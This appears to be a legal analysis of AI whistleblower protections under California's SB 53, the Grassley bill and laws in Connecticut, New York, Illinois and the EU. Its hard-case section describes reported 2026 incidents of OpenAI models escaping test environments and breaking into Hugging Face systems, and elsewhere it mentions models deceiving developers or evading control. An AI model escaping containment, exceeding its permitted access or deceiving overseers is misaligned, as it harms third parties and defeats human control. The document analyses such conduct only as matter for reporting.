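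SB 53 does not mention former employees, though a company can still damage their chances of finding another job or withhold money they expect to receive. The Grassley bill forbids employers to blacklist former employees and contractors or to discriminate in the terms of "post-employment". If OpenAI threatened to cancel a former researcher's vested equity because he wrote to a senator about stolen model weights, the bill would give him a strong claim. It would not help him if he lost the equity for criticizing the company in a newspaper.

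The San Francisco Public Press criticizes SB 53 for not mentioning this kind of threat to equity, but the act forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. An exit agreement that took away a safety researcher's equity for contacting the Attorney General might well break that rule, especially if she signed it while still an employee.

LawAI also points out that SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's family. In the Bay Area, both members of a couple often work in AI, so a company may be able to pressure an employee through her husband's job. The Grassley bill does not mention relatives either.

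### Who may receive a report

A covered employee may report a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She may go straight to the government without warning her employer first. The Grassley bill would also allow this, but New York's law usually requires the warning.

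Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53 does not specify whether "Attorney General" refers to California's or the federal one. The rest of the act makes it fairly clear that the term refers to California's, since it lets covered employees use a hotline that California's Attorney General runs and requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature an annual summary of their reports. The federal Attorney General would presumably count as a federal authority anyway.

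SB 53 does not define "federal authority", so it is less clear whether the term covers a member of Congress, a question that both Luskin and LawAI raise. An employer could argue that a single senator has no authority over the company because she cannot order it to do anything. The Grassley bill avoids this dispute by expressly protecting reports to any member or committee of Congress. It also protects reports to any "regulatory or law enforcement agency", federal or not, so a report to California's Attorney General would probably qualify. People who testify in an official investigation or help with one are protected too.

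A report made inside the company may be unprotected if it goes to the wrong person. Suppose a biologist tells the company's head of compliance about a catastrophic risk. If he isn't her superior, SB 53 protects her report only if he is himself a covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. He may not qualify on the narrow reading of "covered employee". The Grassley bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that he had authority to deal with the problem, even if she was wrong.

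Neither measure protects an employee who warns a colleague who lacks such authority. She may need to do this to find out whether her fears are reasonable, since safety researchers usually check surprising results with each other.

#### The Office of Emergency Services

A covered employee who warns California's Office of Emergency Services about a catastrophic risk is protected only if the warning also reveals a violation of law. The state's general whistleblower statute allows reports to any government agency, but only about violations. The legislature wrote the office's duties separately from the list of people who may receive an employee's warning about catastrophic risk, and left the office off that list. This is strange, because the office receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents and their summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

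The office must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. An employee could presumably use this process too, but the act does not forbid her employer from punishing her for it. The office also does not have to review her report, since it must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

Employees may lack protection if they report an incident to the office before the company's own reporting deadline has passed. Suppose a model deceives its developer in a way that counts as a critical safety incident, and an employee reports it to the office three days later. Unless the incident poses an imminent risk, the company has 15 days to report it and so has not yet broken the law. The employee would therefore struggle to claim that she had reported a violation. If she is a covered employee, it would be safer to tell the Attorney General that the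 deception poses a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General may then pass her report to other state agencies, including the office.

#### Confidentiality and public warnings

The Assembly committee explains that, under existing law, officials must keep a hotline caller's identity and the employer's name confidential while they first review the call. LawAI is therefore not quite right that SB 53's external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from the state public records law. But a caller cannot be sure that her name will stay secret after the first review, and an employer may recognize her from the details of her complaint.

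SB 53 does not explicitly protect an employee who warns the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent. The Grassley bill does not list the press or the public as recipients either. If a covered employee told the Attorney General that her company planned to release a dangerous model the next morning and got no answer, SB 53 would not explicitly protect her for then calling a journalist.

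### The anonymous internal process

SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to set up a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report catastrophic risks and violations of the act's transparency rules. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

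This process gives employees only part of what the signatories of the 2024 letter asked for, because it sends concerns to the board but not to regulators or an independent organization. Smaller frontier developers do not have to create one. According to LawAI's count in January, only OpenAI was required to have such a process, and staff at xAI had no right to one.

The quarterly reports may be the most valuable part, because they prevent middle managers from hiding a concern from the directors. If a disaster followed, the directors would find it hard to claim they hadn't been told. The monthly updates help the employee judge whether to go to the government. If the Grassley bill became law, a series of updates showing that the company had done nothing would also be good evidence that it had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. The bill does not require employers to create an internal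 process.

But the legislature did not explain what makes a process reasonable. LawAI worries that a company might put the process under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who could be the subject of a complaint. It also expects companies to be able to identify many anonymous reporters, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. For example, if only the safety team can use the process, and only three people on the team saw a particular test result, a manager who reads a complaint about that result has only three likely suspects.

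LawAI argues that California's general whistleblower statute should protect any employee who uses the process to report a violation of law. But SB 53 only requires companies to open the process to covered employees, so they might not give other employees access.

#### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee may use the internal process if she believes "in good faith", meaning honestly, that her information indicates a danger or a violation. But section 1107.1 forbids retaliation only if she has "reasonable cause to believe" it, which also requires sensible grounds.

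Suppose a tester misreads a log and honestly concludes that a model has copied itself to an outside server. A careful colleague would have noticed that the log recorded a routine backup. She reports her concern through the anonymous process, the company works out who she is, and her manager fires her. As LawAI points out, she has no claim for retaliation under section 1107.1 because her belief was unreasonable, even though she used the process as the legislature intended. She might still argue under California's common law that her dismissal violated public policy.

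Having different standards makes some sense. An unfounded report inside the company takes up little more than a few hours of someone's time, so the legislature could let people make one easily. A false accusation to the government might do the company much more harm, which is a reason to demand better grounds. But this justifies the higher standard only for reports to outsiders. If the legislature wants employees to raise half-formed worries internally, it should protect them when they do. It could have forbidden retaliation for any good-faith use of the internal process and kept the reasonable cause requirement for everything else.

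The Grassley bill requires reasonable belief for both internal and external reports. The tester who misread the log would also lose under the bill, but the bill would not have first encouraged her to report by setting a lower standard.

### What an employee can win

#### The penalty for retaliation

California may fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, an amount set by its existing Labor Code and not raised by SB 53. The act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies when a large developer fails to publish a required document, misleads people about risk, conceals an incident or ignores its own framework, but it does not cover retaliation. Greenberg Traurig's general warning about non-compliance mentions the $1 million penalty alongside employees' lawsuits, which could lead employers to think the penalty also covers retaliation.

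The maximum penalty for breaking a safety promise is therefore a hundred times the maximum for firing the employee who reported it. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, earns $10,000 in about ten minutes. LawAI reasonably concludes that the fine won't deter such a company, and that a lawsuit by the employee is more likely to.

#### Proving retaliation

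Section 1107.1 divides the burden of proof much as the 2009 stimulus act did. Once the employee shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The Grassley bill would adopt the rules of the whistleblower statute for airline workers, which are similar.

This rule would have mattered to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who disagrees with OpenAI about why it fired him. If the Grassley bill had been law and his memo about weak security had counted as a protected report, he would only have had to show that the memo contributed to his firing. OpenAI would then have had to prove, to the higher standard, that it would have fired him for the alleged leak alone.

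#### Getting the job back

SB 53 provides strong early relief. Under the text on FindLaw, a covered employee can ask a superior court for an injunction, an order that could stop the company from punishing her while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing the order would frighten other employees into silence, and the company cannot suspend the order merely by appealing. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

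Quick reinstatement is important because a lawsuit can take years, and a safety researcher's knowledge of a company's models may be out of date within months. But a judge cannot easily order managers to trust her again. They might restore her job and salary but invite her to fewer meetings.

The Grassley bill contains no similar provision of its own, but the airline procedure it would adopt allows the Secretary of Labor to order a worker's reinstatement before a full hearing. That procedure also gives the worker only 90 days to complain to the Secretary, even though the bill would generally let her sue later in federal court, up to six years after the retaliation or three years after she learned the key facts.

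#### Money

If a whistleblower wins under the Grassley bill, her employer must reinstate her with the same seniority, pay twice the wages she lost, with interest, and compensate her for other losses, including her legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for two years would receive $1.2 million in back pay, before interest and other compensation.

SB 53 is much less clear about remedies. It allows the court to make the company pay an employee's attorney's fees if she wins, which is important because few people could otherwise afford to sue a large AI company. But Luskin complains that the act does not spell out back pay, restored benefits, or compensatory and punitive damages. Greenberg Traurig and LawAI think employees can recover damages. They are probably right, since the act preserves every remedy available under other California laws, but an employee may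 have to spend time and money persuading a court. The company can use that uncertainty to offer her a low settlement.

#### Arbitration

Many employers require workers to agree in advance to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The hearing is usually closed to the public and held without a jury, so the public may never learn what the employee reported. The Grassley bill would make such an agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower's claim. Luskin notes that SB 53 permits these agreements.

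California may have had little choice, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that restrict arbitration agreements. Congress can make exceptions to the Act, but restricting arbitration is one of the few improvements that California could not easily make by amending SB 53.

### The dispute over whether the protection is real

Several groups that supported early drafts of SB 53 were unhappy with the final version. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, told the San Francisco Public Press that the narrower definition of who could report threatened transparency and accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for government transparency, said the legislature had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats. She added that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much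 damage a risk would cause. Luskin expects so much litigation over the definitions that the law will be "all but unusable" for whistleblowers.

The San Francisco Public Press goes further and calls the protections an illusion. It compares SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railroads, and finds that those laws protect contractors as well as employees and let them report any safety hazard. But part of the article's argument depends on a misreading of the list of critical safety incidents. Rosenberg's point about the crystal ball is also exaggerated, since an employee needs reasonable cause rather than proof.

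SB 53 gave most AI employees in California a new protection, covering reports of a safety practice that might be legal. Federal laws on other industries and New York's general statute already offered similar protection, but Senator Wiener defended SB 53 as "a very bold new step" and said that, as far as he knew, it was the first law to protect such reports.

In their letter to the Assembly committee, the business groups that preferred existing law cited a Labor Code section on unsafe working conditions and claimed that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to the public. But Sarbanes-Oxley deals mainly with fraud against shareholders, and protection for reports about working conditions does not cover dangers outside the workplace.

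Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, gave the fullest explanation for limiting who could report. He said AI companies had worried about bad publicity and insiders revealing trade secrets. He argued that if the law protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. Encode was trying to protect the public without letting companies be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

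The risk of exposing secrets would be a good reason to restrict warnings to the press, but SB 53 already leaves those unprotected. It protects a covered employee's reports only to senior or responsible colleagues, the Attorney General and federal authorities, and her report is exempt from public records requests. A contracted red-teamer who has tested a model already knows its secrets, so letting her tell the Attorney General in confidence would hardly expose them. Gandhi's concern about unfair complaints is stronger, since even a confidential complaint can lead to an expensive investigation. But the law protects only complaints made with reasonable cause, and that requirement would work equally well for contractors. In November 2025 Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

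## How other states and the European Union treat AI whistleblowers

California's SB 53 uses one definition of catastrophe both to regulate companies and to protect their whistleblowers. Connecticut adopted most of this definition but only to protect whistleblowers, while New York adopted nearly all of it but only to regulate companies. The European Union protects people who report breaches of its AI law, which describes the danger much more broadly.

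| | How it defines the danger | How it protects the reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, SB 5 (since October 2026) | California's figures, but without a model's escape from control | Special protection for covered employees |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | California's definition | No special protection; the state's general whistleblower law applies |
| Illinois, SB 315 | A framework similar to SB 53 | The general whistleblower law already covers substantial and specific dangers |
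| European Union, AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no casualty figure | Protection for reports of breaches of the Act |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | California's figures, with a shorter list of causes | Some whistleblower protection |

### Connecticut

Connecticut's law resembles the first substantive version of SB 53, which defined an AI catastrophe only to establish what employees could report. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which Governor Ned Lamont signed on May 27, covers subjects as varied as companion chatbots and teacher training, but its second section concerns frontier developers. *Connecticut's AI legislation*, a guide by the law firm Davis Polk, notes that this section deals only with whistleblower protection and requires no public disclosures from developers.

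Most of the definition of catastrophic risk comes from California law, including the casualty and damage thresholds and the single-incident requirement. But the drafters kept only two of California's three kinds of incident: expert-level help with weapons, and unsupervised cyberattacks or crimes. They left out the third, in which a model evades the control of its developer or user.

This omission is inconsistent with the section's definition of a covered employee, which may include someone responsible for the risk of losing control of a model. An engineer could qualify because her job is to prevent an escape, but have no protection when she warns that one is likely. To be protected, she would have to explain what the model might do next. If she reasonably believed that it would shut down a power grid, she could call that a cyberattack. If she feared that it would kill people by accident,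 or could not say what it would do, her warning would probably fall outside the definition.

The drafters also narrowed the definition in two less obvious ways. They defined a cyberattack as unauthorized access that impairs data or a system, so a model that quietly copied military secrets would not qualify on that ground, although it might have committed theft. The definition also refers to a "frontier model", a term the section never explains. A court would probably take it to mean a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If so, employees could not report a danger from a smaller model, which California's Labor Code allows them to do.

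The act covers more than SB 53 in one respect, because it counts a company as a frontier developer even if it only intends to train a model above the computing threshold. An employee could therefore warn about a first large training run before it started.

#### What the law forbids

The most serious weakness may be in the ban on retaliation. The legislature prohibited any "rule, regulation, policy or contract" that allows a developer to punish a whistleblower. Davis Polk summarizes this as a ban on retaliation, which is surely what legislators wanted. But read literally, it covers a company's rules and contracts rather than an individual decision to fire someone. If a manager dismissed a safety tester on his own initiative, the company could say that it had no policy allowing it. The tester might reply that by upholding the dismissal, the company adopted such a policy in practice, but she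 should not have to make this argument.

The Connecticut section doesn't specify who may receive a report of catastrophic risk, either. California's list of recipients includes the Attorney General, superiors and certain colleagues. The Connecticut act mentions the same superiors and colleagues, but in a ban on company rules that let them retaliate. The drafters seem to have rearranged California's sentence and lost the list of recipients. An employee could therefore argue that the act protects a report to anyone, even a journalist. Her employer would answer that the rest of the section concerns reports inside the company.

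The act requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting process much like California's by January 1, 2027. They must give the employee "reasonable updates" rather than monthly ones. As in California, she needs only good faith to use the process but must have reasonable cause to be protected.

The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a tenth of California's penalty for retaliation. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction, which the company cannot suspend by appealing. Davis Polk contrasts this enforcement with SB 53, which lets employees sue. The act preserves remedies under other laws, but Connecticut's general whistleblower law may not help someone who reported a danger that broke no law. *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026) describes that law as covering people who report illegal or suspected illegal conduct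 to the proper authorities or take part in investigations of it.

Connecticut does not require developers to publish safety frameworks or report incidents, so their staff have few new violations to report. In California, a tester whose company skipped its promised safety tests could report a breach of SB 53. In Connecticut, she would have to connect the missing tests to a catastrophic risk, which she might be unable to do without the test results.

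The act's history gives some support to the idea that legislators find it easier to protect whistleblowers than to regulate AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* says that a more comprehensive bill passed the state Senate in 2025 but failed after Lamont threatened a veto. This support is weak because the 2026 act still imposed many duties on companies that use AI for other purposes.

### New York

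New York's RAISE Act began with wider whistleblower protection than California enacted. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March of that year, would have protected employees who warned the developer or the state's Attorney General about "critical harm". The bill defined this as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon or a model's criminal conduct. An employee needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed an unreasonable or substantial risk of such harm, "regardless of the employer's compliance with applicable law". The bill also covered contractors, unpaid advisers who worked on these risks, and corporate officers.

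The bill no longer contained any of these protections when the legislature passed it in June 2025, as the New York State Senate's later version shows. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), another law firm's guide, attributes the removal to amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, but the text those amendments replaced already lacked the protections.

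The whistleblower section was deleted because the office of Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with Gounardes, believed that New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in it, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. That was largely right, since section 740 of that law covers contractors and reports of danger. But the deleted section would have let an employee go straight to the Attorney General, whereas section 740 usually requires her to tell her employer first. It would also have covered reports of an unlikely disaster, because even a small chance of mass death may be an unreasonable risk, while section 740 requires the danger to be specific.

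Bores's argument became weaker after the bill passed. The June version prohibited a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An employee who warned of such a deployment could have been reporting a violation of law, and section 740 protects those reports without requiring separate proof of danger. The 2026 amendments removed the prohibition, so the employee must now show either that the danger is substantial and specific or that the company has broken one of the act's remaining rules.

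#### The governor's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble California's SB 53. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported in December 2025 that AI companies had urged her to do this. Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* argued that copying the California law would be largely redundant because large developers already had to obey it in California. It also quoted a source who saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill.

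The final text from the New York State Legislature repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the case of a model that evades control. Hochul adopted California's rules for developers but not its protections for their employees, so New York applies the definition only to what companies must assess, publish and report.

Those rules will still be useful to employees when the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a large developer ignores its own safety framework, a contractor there will be able to report a violation of law under section 740. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic risk does not cover contractors. Developers will also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, so an employee who knows about an incident will not have to wait as long before she can say that her company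 failed to report it.

New York also makes it easier than California does for employees to tell whether the law covers their employer. Large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and according to Cooley, the office must publish a list of the developers that file. An employee who finds her company on the list will have good evidence that the act applies, without having to know how much computing power the company has used.

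As in California, the office must accept incident reports from the public but does not have to review them. A worker who uses this channel must rely on section 740 for protection.

#### The Attorney General's invitation

In 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, issued an alert inviting AI workers to report "unsafe or illegal conduct" through a confidential online portal. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq describes the alert as industry-wide, so it is not limited to frontier developers or safety teams. For example, a programmer at a small company that sells an unsafe medical chatbot could use the portal.

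The invitation is broader than the enforcement powers James cited. She said she could enforce laws including the RAISE Act (starting in 2027), the state's data security law, and the federal law against computer hacking, and could use her general power to act against illegal conduct. If a company lawfully releases a dangerous model, a report may give her useful information but no obvious case to bring.

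The portal also creates no new protection from retaliation. An engineer who reports a danger there without first telling her supervisor could lose the protection of section 740, unless one of its exceptions applies. She might reasonably assume that reporting is safe because an official has asked for confidential reports. Confidentiality makes it harder for her employer to identify her, but it doesn't give her a legal claim if she is identified.

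### Illinois

Illinois's general whistleblower statute already protected reports of danger when the state's legislators took up frontier AI. An Illinois engineer who warns the government about a dangerous model therefore doesn't have to estimate likely deaths or belong to a safety team to be protected.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes Illinois's framework as similar to California's SB 53. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to a summary of an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California has no such requirement, and New York dropped one from the RAISE Act.

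Audits could make an employee's warning easier to check. Suppose she tells the government that her company's published safety tests never took place. Without an audit, an official would have to compare her account with the company's, but an independent auditor should have looked for the test records. The audit could also expose a violation that no employee was willing to report. It would be much less useful for a new danger missing from the company's framework, since an auditor checks compliance with existing commitments. The public would still depend on someone inside the company, whom the general statute protects, to report that danger.

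### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has extended the directive to breaches of that Act. The Act makes some failures to control danger illegal, so the directive can protect people who report them. Before that date, an AI worker could use the directive only if the conduct she reported also fell under another covered law, such as the rules on product safety or data protection.

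The directive protects only reports of legal breaches, but it defines a breach broadly, including conduct that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules as well as conduct that is plainly unlawful. A worker needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true, and she may report a breach that has not yet happened but is very likely to.

What a whistleblower can report therefore depends on the duties in the AI Act. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which arise from the models' advanced capabilities and could spread widely and seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. If a biologist finds that her company has released a model that helps people make pathogens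 and has plainly inadequate safeguards, she can report a failure to reduce a systemic risk without having to show that the model might hurt more than 50 people.

This resembles the Grassley bill's protection for reports of a failure to respond appropriately to danger, except that in Europe the failure is also illegal. An authority that receives the biologist's report can order the company to act. The limit is also similar, since she may have no breach to report if the company is handling the danger properly. The duties also cover models placed on the EU market, so it may be hard to report a danger from a model that a company uses only internally.

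The directive covers far more people than SB 53. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work because of the report. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another justified reason for its actions. She cannot sign these rights away, even in an arbitration agreement.

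A whistleblower may also be able to go to the press. The EU's whistleblower directive protects public disclosure if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action, normally within three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The 2024 "right to warn" letter called for something similar when other processes had failed, but did not specify who would decide whether they had failed. The directive sets a deadline for the authorities and leaves disputes to the courts.

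#### The AI Office's reporting tool

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can use the tool to send them updates and ask questions. The tool is meant for suspected breaches, so it would help for someone with a more general fear about AI to explain which duty the company may have failed to meet.

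For about the first eight months after the tool opened, the directive did not cover reports that concerned only the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has protected workers who make such reports, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The tool may be less safe for the people with the most to report. Many work in California, and the directive works through the employment laws of EU member states. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office evidence about a model sold in Europe, but she probably could not use the directive if her American employer fired her. SB 53 might not help either, because the AI Office is neither California's Attorney General nor a US federal authority. She would be better protected if she also sent the evidence to the Attorney General, although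 the company might claim it fired her only for the report to Europe.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes an early draft that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, privately shared with members of Congress. The draft would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. It also uses California's figures for a different purpose, to limit when the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

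The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This list includes escape, which Connecticut left out, but omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons in California's definition. Only the Department of Commerce could act on a qualifying risk, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

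A high threshold is easier to defend here than in a whistleblower law, because blocking a model may cost a company billions of dollars and take a useful product away from millions of people. If Congress used the same test for employees' reports, it would protect an engineer only once the danger was bad enough to justify shutting the model down.

The draft would also require outside evaluators to review developers and their models regularly, and to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the department within 72 hours. It would protect employees who report such a risk but not require them to do so.

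California's figures have so far spread mainly to laws and proposals written specifically for frontier AI. The Grassley bill, section 740, Illinois's general whistleblower statute and the EU directive do not use them. Connecticut is the clearest case of a legislature using the figures mainly to decide which employees to protect.

Anthropic's draft could also change what employees in California can report. Baker Botts expects it to override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If those included SB 53's transparency rules, a safety tester could no longer report her company for breaking them, even if California's ban on retaliation survived. She would need equally strong protection for reporting violations of the federal rules that replaced them.

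## The definitions tested on hard cases

Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer in California counts as a covered employee and writes to the state's Attorney General. Both SB 53 and the Grassley bill would cover her and a report to that official, so her protection depends on what she reports. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026 and Congress has not passed the Grassley bill, so a lawyer advising her would have to predict what a court would do from the wording, with some help from decisions about federal employees. The lawyer could make some of these predictions with much more confidence than others.

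### A model that leaves its test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face's. The company mainly blamed a highly capable research model that it had kept for internal use. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI came forward on July 21 and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards for the evaluation. Reuters later reported that a client of the tech firm Modal was also a victim.

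Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two accounts published on August 26, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only July 7 to 13, but the preceding weeks matter more for a potential whistleblower. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behavior behind the break-in had emerged more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

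Suppose an engineer noticed these signs in June and warned the Attorney General that the next evaluation could reach other companies' systems. Her warning could easily meet part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because a model that leaves its test environment evades its developer's control. It wouldn't matter that OpenAI had never released the model, since the definition covers a company's "development" and "use" of a model as well as its deployment.

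The harm may be too small to meet the definition. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models is unlikely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in property damage. The engineer's best argument would be that if the agents could find and exploit unknown flaws without supervision, they might have entered a hospital's network. A court would have to accept this as a foreseeable and material risk, and it might not do so without evidence of what the agents could do to a hospital.

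The engineer might do better to report a violation. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms", and to comply with that description. If OpenAI had promised to isolate its evaluations or stop them after an escape, and managers had ignored the promise, she could report the breach without estimating casualties. If the promise were vaguer, she would have to base her report on the danger itself.

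Under the Grassley bill, she could report a failure to respond to a danger. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the Federal Circuit noted that employees had won such cases by showing either past harm or "detailed circumstances giving rise to a likelihood of impending harm". Repeated escapes and a date for the next evaluation would fit that description well, and the company's inaction would be the failure to respond. OpenAI could still argue that a break-in at another technology company did not endanger the public.

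The engineer has two other arguments under the bill. She might be able to report a security vulnerability after all, because a weakness that lets an agent escape may also let a thief in. She could also report a likely federal crime. Merken and Scarcella explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026) that prosecutors could use existing cyber laws against a company that recklessly or knowingly allowed an autonomous system to commit a crime. For federal employees, a violation need only be imminent, as the Federal Circuit noted in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008). But the engineer would need reasonable grounds to attribute the agents' conduct to her employer, which is harder than showing that the agents might hack someone.

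Her protection would also depend on when she spoke. If she had given the same warning in March, before the behavior appeared, the events of July would not make her belief reasonable. The Federal Circuit asks what a disinterested observer could have concluded from the facts the employee knew or could readily have learned, and in March that observer might have called her warning a guess. By June, she would have had a good claim under the bill, but her claim of catastrophic risk under SB 53 would still have been doubtful.

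### Forty-nine deaths and fifty-one

SB 53's casualty threshold is death or serious injury to "more than 50" people, which clearly excludes even 50. The law can therefore protect a warning that an incident may kill 51 people, but not a warning that it will kill exactly 49 and seriously injure nobody. LawAI concludes that 49 deaths are apparently not bad enough for an employee to take to the government, even if her company is ignoring them.

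In practice, the difference is smaller than it looks. Serious injuries also count, and few disasters kill 49 people without seriously injuring two more. Employees also have to predict a range of outcomes. Suppose a tester thinks that a cyberattack by an unsupervised model would kill between 19 and 79 people, with every number equally likely. The average is 49, but 29 of the 61 possible outcomes are above 50. She can honestly report a nearly 50 percent chance that the attack would pass the threshold, which is surely a material risk.

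The threshold of 50 matters most when something limits the possible toll. A model that could seize the controls of one 40-seat aircraft could kill everyone on board without reaching 50, unless the aircraft might also hit people on the ground. An employer could probably argue successfully that this risk falls outside the definition, despite the severity of the harm.

The Grassley bill would treat 49 deaths and 51 deaths alike, provided the company had failed to respond properly. The Federal Circuit's 2010 opinion cites some federal employees' cases that involved much smaller harms. One employee reported sandblasting that had made him cough up blood and threatened other workers' health. Another complained that residue from missiles irritated his eyes and skin. A court that protected these complaints would very likely accept 49 deaths as substantial in an AI engineer's case.

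### A small chance of a thousand deaths

SB 53's casualty threshold includes a 2 percent chance of 1,000 deaths but excludes a certainty of 49 deaths. The excluded case is more than twice as bad in expected deaths, 49 compared with 20.

This happens because SB 53 sets a threshold for the harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured) but not for its probability. The only limit on probability is that the risk must be "foreseeable and material". A one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths, or 0.001 expected deaths, probably isn't material, but the act gives courts no threshold between one in a million and 2 percent.

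A 2 percent chance of such a disaster should count as a material risk. A company that released 50 models, each with an independent 2 percent chance of causing one, would have about a 64 percent chance of causing at least one. Any sensible board would consider that material, and the risk doesn't become trivial because an employee is looking at only one of the models.

The employee might still fail the added requirement of a "specific and substantial danger" if California judges followed the federal cases on likelihood. The Federal Circuit has refused to protect reports of a danger "only potentially arising in the future". In 2010 it described the successful cases as involving harm that had happened or was "likely to result in the reasonably foreseeable future", and a 2 percent chance is not likely in the ordinary sense of the word.

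A good argument the other way comes from one of the cases that the Federal Circuit counts in employees' favor. An employee of an agency that transported nuclear weapons objected to a plan to put people without proper training in charge of safety. Presumably nobody thought a nuclear accident was more likely than not, but the employee's detailed allegations were enough to bring the complaint before the Merit Systems Protection Board. The decision established only that the Board could hear the complaint, so it would support an AI employee's claim but not settle it.

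She would be in a much stronger position if she had evidence for the 2 percent. Suppose testers had run a model 500 times in a simulated water system, and in ten runs it had poisoned the supply without anyone telling it to. She could explain the mechanism, and a judge could see that the 2 percent measured a real weakness, though the simulation might not match a real waterworks. If the 2 percent were only her intuition, the employer could call the danger speculative.

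The Grassley bill raises the same problem about likelihood, and she would also have to show a poor response to the danger. SB 53 is slightly better for her because under its definition a risk can be serious without being probable, but the question of likelihood remains open under both.

### Hundreds of deaths, one attack at a time

Suppose a model coaches forty unconnected people through making a poison gas, and each of them kills eight people, for a total of 320 deaths. SB 53 requires more than 50 casualties "arising from a single incident involving a foundation model" doing one of the listed things, and no single attack reaches that number.

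An employee could argue that the incident is what the model does, rather than what its users do later. If the model had posted one set of instructions on a public forum and forty people had followed it, all 320 deaths would arguably arise from a single incident. This reading of the words is natural, but it is much weaker for forty separate conversations, because the model has acted forty separate times. The employee could call them one "course of conduct", but the legislature deleted that phrase from the bill.

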